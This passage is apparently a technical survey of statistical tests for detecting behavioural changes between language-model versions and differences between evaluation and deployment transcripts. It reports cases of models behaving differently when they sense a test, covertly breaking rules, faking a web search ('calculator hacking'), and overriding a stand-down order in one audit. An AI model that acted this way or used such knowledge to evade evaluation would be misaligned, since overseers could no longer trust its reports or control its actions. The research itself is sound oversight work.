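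Richter and colleagues also repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch on identical models. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of three models, while the betting test stayed below 5% for all three. That 8.3% is only two of 24 runs per model, so the theory is better evidence about false alarms than the experiment. They say their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which may never appear in general testing. Random noise in the scorer slowed detection but didn't prevent it.

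Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use betting to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. Their method, SOLD, uses a judge model to choose which prompts people should label and corrects the judge's estimate as the labels arrive. The same design could compare the safety of two model versions if the labels recorded harm instead of correctness.

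In simulations with 3,000 prompts and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, SOLD needed between 23 and 159 labelled prompts when the versions gave the same final answer to 85% of the prompts. When every pair of answers differed, as free-text answers usually do, it needed between 128 and 1,535. Choosing prompts to minimise the variance of the estimate, which mostly means labelling those where the judge's verdict is uncertain, took over six times as many labels as SOLD on average. This method rarely checks the judge's confident verdicts, so it has to bet cautiously in case one of them is badly wrong.

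### Asking a language model what changed

All the harm-score methods need someone to name the harm first. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have a language model propose the difference and then test it on data that played no part in the proposal:

1. Group the prompts by topic, give both versions the same prompts, and set some prompts aside for validation.
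2. For each topic, show a strong language model about 20 outputs from each version and ask it to describe how they differ.
3. Give that description to a second language model, along with one held-out prompt and output at a time. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the output fits the description of the first version, without knowing which version wrote it.
4. Test whether the first version's outputs get higher ratings, and correct for the number of descriptions. The correction keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5%.

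This method resembles a classifier two-sample test (C2ST) in which the classifier is a sentence. It splits the sample, which leaves fewer examples to learn from, but a pretrained language model can make a reasonable guess from 20 examples, while a network trained from scratch on so few usually can't.

To check the method on known differences, Pope and colleagues told one copy of a model to answer like a person with a certain trait, such as an interest in acquiring power. They ran this check four times for each of 36 traits. In every run, at least one validated description identified the trait, even though the prompts were about other traits. They then examined three real changes to models. The table gives the average number of validated descriptions, and its column headings give the number proposed.

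| Change | Personality statements (135) | Unfinished sentences (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) | Ratings per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 | 120 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 | 200 |
| Making the model forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | under 1 | 400 |

In the fact-editing experiment, a broad search found that a model with an edited fact about Tirana, the capital of Albania, began to bring up politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts. The model also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard benchmark that reads only a "Yes" or "No" token showed almost no change.

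With 50 matched prompts, a developer could use 20 to propose one description and the other 30 to test it, which gives 60 ratings, one for each version's output on each prompt. By Pope and colleagues' planning formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require an AUC of about 0.69, meaning that a random output from the first version scores higher than a random one from the second 69% of the time. The descriptions that passed for the reasoning-trained model had average AUCs between 0.70 and 0.74. Those for the unfinished sentences in the Harry Potter experiment averaged 0.59, and detecting a difference of that size with the same probability would take about 250 ratings.

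Rare failures are still hard to detect. If the new version fails 5% of the time, 36% of 20-output samples will contain no failures, so the language model may have nothing to describe. If the old version fails 1% of the time, even a description that perfectly identified failures would have an AUC of only 0.52. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare or adversarial failures because it evaluates typical outputs. The results also depend on the rating model. In the fact-editing experiment, the average number of validated descriptions ranged from 14 to 29 across three rating models.

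### What an auditor learns from a rejection

After a kernel test rejects, any pattern the auditor sees in the outputs with extreme witness values is only a hypothesis, because it was found by looking at the data. If the 20 highest-ranked outputs all mention chemistry, the auditor needs new outputs to find out whether the versions differ on chemistry.

A classifier can also rank held-out outputs by its confidence. If it uses word counts, its weights show which words separate the versions, but weights on a text embedding are hard to interpret because a single coordinate rarely has a clear meaning. In either case, the classifier may have relied on a trivial difference, such as a change in punctuation, because it was the easiest way to tell the versions apart.

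A named hypothesis is easier to act on. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of monitor for an AI system that drafts clinical notes. One kind trained a classifier on embeddings, and the other had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about each note. After a known update, the embedding monitor detected the change sooner, because the update had altered the overall structure of the notes. But the hospital's operations team found the questions more useful. The answers showed that doctors were making fewer edits to restructure notes or remove redundant content, which matched what the doctors reported.

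The questions detected the change faster when it was narrow. On restaurant reviews, where the share mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%, the language model quickly found the right question. Its monitor was only slightly slower than one given the true direction of the change. Zhou and colleagues caution that such a question may describe something that merely accompanies the real cause.

A validated description can also be partly wrong. It passes if it helps the second model identify the source of an output, so a description with one accurate clause can pass even if several others are inaccurate. Methods that skip validation need even more caution. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) lists differences prompt by prompt, groups similar ones, and keeps a group only if one model accounts for at least 65% of it. A group of 20 independent differences would pass that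 filter by chance alone about a quarter of the time.

### Running a broad test and a harm-score test together

A harm-score test has the best chance of finding an expected harm, and a broad test may find one that nobody expected. A developer who runs both needs to correct for multiple testing, as with several bandwidths. Bonferroni would split a 5% significance level into 2.5% for each test, but the split can be unequal. A developer who cares most about the expected harm could run the harm-score test at 4% and the broad test at 1%.

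Splitting the 5% significance level between a harm-score test and a broad test moderately reduces the power of the test given the larger share. A harm-score test with 80% power at the 5% level has about 77% at 4% and 70% at 2.5%. A broad test with 80% power at 5% would have about 56% at 1%. When the test compares failure counts, the split can also determine whether a result is significant. For example, zero failures in one version against five in the other gives a one-sided p-value of 0.028, which is significant at 4% but not at 2.5%.

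The developer can recover some of the lost power, because versions with identical outputs must also have identical harm scores:

1. Report that the outputs differ if the harm-score test has a p-value of at most 0.04 or the broad test has one of at most 0.01.
2. If so, also report that the harm scores differ if the harm-score p-value is at most 0.05.

If the versions are identical, step 1 raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, and step 2 runs only after such an alarm. If they differ only in ways that leave the harm scores unchanged, any difference reported in step 1 is real, and step 2 raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. So a developer with p-values of 0.003 from the broad test and 0.045 from the harm-score test can report both differences, although 0.045 would have failed the stricter limit.

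A permutation test can also use the same shuffles for both statistics and set a joint threshold that accounts for the dependence between them, as MMDAgg does for kernels with different bandwidths. One can add the harm-score kernel to that collection.

Betting tests are even easier to combine. If neither of two wealths is expected to grow under the null hypothesis, their weighted average isn't either, so the limit of 20 still applies. With weights of 0.8 for the harm score and 0.2 for the broad test, the combined wealth reaches 20 if the harm-score wealth reaches 25, the broad wealth reaches 100, or both reach 20. Zhou and colleagues averaged their embedding and question monitors this way in the clinical-notes study and its companion experiments, and the combination was the fastest or close to it on every dataset.

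A developer who tests every update also has to consider false alarms across updates. Twelve independent tests a year at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years, even if no update changed anything. For SOLD, Zhou and colleagues suggest using the final wealth from each test in a procedure that limits the expected share of alarms that are false across all updates.

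## Comparing evaluation transcripts with deployment transcripts

A developer can also use a two-sample test to compare one model version's transcripts from safety evaluations with its transcripts from real use. Evaluation results are a poor guide to deployment if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being evaluated.

Whether evaluations look like real use is a separate question from whether the model behaves differently in evaluation and deployment on comparable tasks. A model can behave the same way in an obviously artificial evaluation as it does in real use, so answering the first question doesn't answer the second.

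### How the mix of tasks misleads both tests

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and no ordinary ones, both in evaluations and in deployment. The developer collects 50 transcripts from each setting.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40 | 1 |
| Ordinary requests | 10 | 49 |
| Expected refusals | 32 | 0.8 |

The model behaves identically in evaluation and deployment, but any reasonable test will reject the hypothesis that the two sets of transcripts come from the same distribution. A classifier that predicts "evaluation" for every harmful request is right 89% of the time. Hiding the requests from the classifier hardly helps, because predicting "evaluation" for every refusal is still right 81% of the time. A kernel test that compares refusals detects the same gap.

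The mix of requests can also hide a real difference. A model might refuse 90% of harmful requests in evaluations but only 40% in deployment. If the evaluation sample contains 20 harmful requests and the deployment sample, chosen by a content filter, contains 45, both samples will contain 18 refusals on average.

A rejection doesn't answer the first question well either. It shows that the transcripts differ, which the developer probably knew already, but not whether they differ in topic, format or the model's replies.

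Real evaluation data can differ from deployment data about as much as in this example. Kaur treats representative test inputs as a separate requirement from sample size, and reports that prompts from two standard attack sets lie apart from 9,089 real user queries in embedding space. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) trained a logistic regression to separate embeddings of 5,000 real users' behaviour from those of 5,000 simulated users. Its held-out accuracy ranged from 91% to 99.6% across simulators. A trained classifier with 91% accuracy needs only 11 new users to reach 93% power. But this experiment compared only users' behaviour, so it doesn't show how a model responds to them.

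*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) shows how such a difference can make a test for something else unreliable. The test compared real benchmark text with synthetic stand-ins to detect whether a model had trained on the benchmark. A classifier given only the text could separate the two (AUC above 0.78), and the test was correct in only 12 of 32 cases. The problem largely disappeared when the stand-ins closely resembled the real text.

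### Holding the task fixed

The remedy is to pair each deployment transcript with an evaluation transcript of the same task. The developer can then set the threshold by swapping labels within pairs, as with matched prompts.

With this design, a kernel test can use the matched form of MMD² given earlier. The same-task kernel that Wang and colleagues use is unsuitable because it needs several runs of each task, and a real deployment conversation happens only once. A C2ST should again keep both members of a pair on the same side of the train-test split.

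A test of the model's behaviour should apply the kernel or classifier only to the model's turns. Otherwise, the test may reject the null hypothesis because simulated users write more neatly than real ones. Even the model's turns contain traces of the setting. For example, a coding agent quotes file names and error messages that differ between real and simulated systems. The model's first reply is the best turn to compare, because everything before it can be identical in both settings.

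### Re-creating 50 coding sessions

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, built pairs like these from 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates tool results while a target model does the work. Petri tried to re-create each session from its first user message. The target model then judged whether the original or the re-creation was more realistic. It saw each pair in both orders, which gave 100 judgments per target model.

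If the judge couldn't tell the re-creation from the original, the re-creation would win half the time. The researchers tried two ways of making it more convincing. In one, the target model criticised each simulated action and Petri revised it. In the other, the target ran inside the real Claude Code software. With either method alone, the re-creation won less than 20% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

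The 100 judgments are not independent, because each task supplies two of them. If a re-creation contains an implausible file listing, the judge will probably notice it in both orders. Suppose the judge is right in both orders on 30 tasks and wrong in both orders on the other 20. If the judgments were independent, 60 correct out of 100 would give a p-value of 0.028. But there are only 50 tasks, and 30 correct out of 50 gives a p-value of 0.10. With one judgment per task, significance at the one-sided 5% level requires at least 32 correct out of 50.

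Using both orders is still worthwhile because a judge that always picks the first transcript is right exactly once on every task, so its bias cancels out. The developer can add up the two judgments for each task and swap labels task by task. Tasks with one right and one wrong judgment drop out of this test. If 20 tasks drop out, the judge must be right on at least 20 of the other 30.

The observed rate of picking the original, 80%, would give a p-value below 0.0001 even if the two judgments on each task always agreed.

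Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared each re-creation with all 50 originals, for 2,500 comparisons per condition. They computed a win rate for each re-creation and based their error bars on those 50 rates, which avoids treating the 2,500 comparisons as independent. But all the rates depend on the same originals, so the error bars don't show how much the results would vary with a different set of deployment sessions.

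These unmatched comparisons were harder for the judge. On Sonnet 4.6, re-creations from unmodified Petri won 31.3% of them, while even the improved re-creations won under 20% of comparisons with their own originals. This fits the general argument for matching.

The judge saw the simulated tool results as well as the model's actions, so its success mainly shows that the environment looks artificial. It doesn't show that the model behaved differently.

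Ahlqvist and colleagues found changes in behaviour when they made a separate set of safety audits more realistic. Misconduct scores rose for Sonnet 4.6 and fell for GPT-5.5. Evaluation awareness may not explain these changes, because the audits themselves also changed. Harmful requests became less blunt, and the share of GPT-5.5 audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72%. In one original audit, GPT-5.5 monitored a power station and overrode an order to stand down shortly before a falsified report was due to go to the regulator. The more realistic version contained neither the order nor the report, and GPT-5.5 stayed within its authority. A two-sample test would have detected the difference between those transcripts without showing what caused it.

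### Regenerating replies in real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, July 2026) holds more of the conversation fixed. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, keep everything up to a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model labels these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour.

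For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation's predictions were correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

In one part of the study, GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in conversations from its own deployment, and the researchers compared the misbehaviour rate of these replies with that of the originals. The model and the conversations came from the same deployment, so a gap between the rates suggests that the test environment changed the model's behaviour.

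The environment accounted for most of the largest forecasting errors. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the production one. So a model can behave differently in a test because the engineering differs, even if it doesn't detect the test.

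Even at the higher rate, a sample of 50 replies would have less than a 2% chance of containing a case of calculator hacking. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

Williams and colleagues also ran a similar test on re-created coding sessions. A judge based on GPT-5.4 received the shared start of an internal coding session and two endings in random order, one real and one with simulated tools, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator was basic, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool calls and read-only network services.

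A win rate near 50% doesn't show that the two kinds of ending have the same distribution. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the distributions very probably differed, but the judge didn't detect the difference.

### Changing only the wording around a request

A simpler way to hold the task fixed is to send the same request twice and change only what the model is told about the situation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026), a study of 37 open models, includes this kind of comparison. On 2,587 pairs of prompts, one 8-billion-parameter model flatly refused 16.5% of tasks when they were presented as real and 10.7% when they were presented as hypothetical.

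They also tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests, comparing the original wording of each request with versions that added four different framings. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the requests where the model's behaviour changed and tests whether more changes went one way than the other. This is equivalent to a permutation test that swaps labels within pairs. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a significant effect after correction for multiple testing.

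Models complied with 18.0% of the original requests on average, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. Both statements made the models more cautious, by nearly the same amount. This is evidence that framing affects behaviour, but it doesn't support the usual account of evaluation awareness, in which models behave better when they think someone is testing them.

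Better evidence comes from experiments that intervene on evaluation awareness. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which models that reasoned explicitly about being evaluated covertly broke rules less often. Removing this reasoning made covert rule-breaking more common.

Detecting effects of this size takes far more than 50 pairs. Suppose a framing lowers the refusal rate by 5.8 percentage points, and switches from refusing to not refusing are twice as common as the reverse. McNemar's test would have about 15% power with 50 pairs and would need about 320 pairs to reach 80%. The same limit would apply to a kernel that compares only refusals.

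### Detecting that a transcript comes from an evaluation

Most work on evaluation awareness addresses the first question, whether evaluations look like real use. It usually doesn't use matched tasks, and it relies on language-model judges, probes of a model's internal activations, and counts of how often a model mentions being tested.

In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 judged whether its own transcripts came from evaluations. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. The judge's reasoning relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. These cues come from the task, so the result doesn't show how the model would act on an ordinary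 request.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, prompted 12 judge models to distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 deployment transcripts. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the performance above chance could come from the task mix. Agents using tools produced 44% of the deployment transcripts but only 24% of the evaluation ones, so a rule that labelled every agent transcript "deployment" would have an AUC of 0.60.

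The model that wrote a transcript also affected the judges' verdicts. In a controlled comparison of deployment transcripts, judges assigned "evaluation" an average probability of 0.41 when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the replies, 0.53 when GPT models did and 0.60 when Gemini models did. Differences between the writing models explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. The effect remained when another model regenerated as many as nine of the final messages.

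If a developer compares a new version's evaluation transcripts with the old version's deployment logs, a rejection could come from the change of version, the change of setting or both. Using deployment transcripts from the new version avoids this problem, but they exist only after release.

Nayan and colleagues tested 37 models on 500 ordinary chat transcripts. The best model had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. To separate format from context, they then used prompts in which benchmark-style and casual wording each appeared in both evaluation and deployment contexts. The best AUC fell to 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing, because it had mostly been recognising the benchmark format. A C2ST could also reach high accuracy by recognising format, and the developer would then learn little about the model from the result.

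Probes read a model's internal activations instead of asking it questions. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*) averaged the activations of Llama 3.3 70B over test-like examples and over deployment-like ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then scored new prompts by projecting their activations onto this direction. Up to scaling, this score is the witness function of an MMD test that uses the inner product of activations as its kernel. Because the direction comes from separate examples, every new prompt can be used for testing.

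The chosen probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone. It classified all the prompts in one deception evaluation as test-like, but only 37% in another. Probes require access to a model's activations, which outside auditors rarely have for commercial models. A high AUC shows that the model's activations differ between test and deployment prompts, but this difference may not affect the model's behaviour.

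Counting explicit remarks about being tested is easier but misses much of a model's evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that a probe separated evaluation prompts from real chats in all six open models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty benchmark showed no sign of awareness. The correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and the awareness judged from the response stayed below 0.19.

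Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this kind of rate comparison for the company's open-weight model Beam. A judge model read Beam's reasoning and answers and counted signs that Beam had noticed it was being tested. The rate was similar on Reflection's safety evaluations and on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, except on jailbreak prompts. On those, Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which would also be a sensible remark to a real user. Because a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, as Reflection acknowledges, similar rates are weak evidence that behaviour is the same in both settings.

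### Choosing a test for long transcripts

No published study seems to run both MMD and a trained C2ST on evaluation and deployment transcripts from the same model. The classifier that separated real from simulated users comes closest, but it was trained on 8,000 embeddings and wasn't compared with a kernel test. Any preference between the tests therefore has to be based on how they work.

Kernel tests that use embeddings work less well on long transcripts. A coding session can include hundreds of tool calls, so an encoder that averages or truncates its input is even more likely to lose one unauthorised deletion than a leaked step in a chat reply. The distance between two sessions would then mostly reflect the programming language and the kind of task. Matching removes much of that variation, but it can't restore details missing from the embedding.

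A C2ST on the same embeddings loses the same details and also needs training data. With 50 pairs, it could train on 25 and then guess which transcript in each of the other 25 came from the evaluation. It would need 18 correct guesses for a significant result. If it were right 70% of the time, its power would be about 51%. A pretrained judge with the same accuracy could be tested on all 50 pairs, which would raise the power to 86%. The judge can also read whole transcripts. In addition, 25 pairs are probably too few to train a new classifier to 70% accuracy on a subtle difference.

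Williams and colleagues improved their judge's instructions over several rounds, and a developer who does the same needs fresh pairs for the final test. The false-alarm rate holds even if the judge is unreliable, because when the two settings are equivalent and the order within each pair is random, even a poor judge is right half the time.

A pretrained judge therefore looks like the best choice for testing realism with 50 pairs. For testing behaviour, a kernel test may do better if the developer first turns each transcript into a few numbers. Another model that isn't told where each transcript came from could give it a harm score, count the destructive commands and record whether the agent asked for permission. An adaptive kernel test could then compare these numbers across all 50 pairs without any training. It would use the size of each difference, whereas a judge's choice gives only the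 direction. The scoring model should be given the agent's actions with as little of the surrounding tool output as possible, because its scores may otherwise also reflect the simulated environment.
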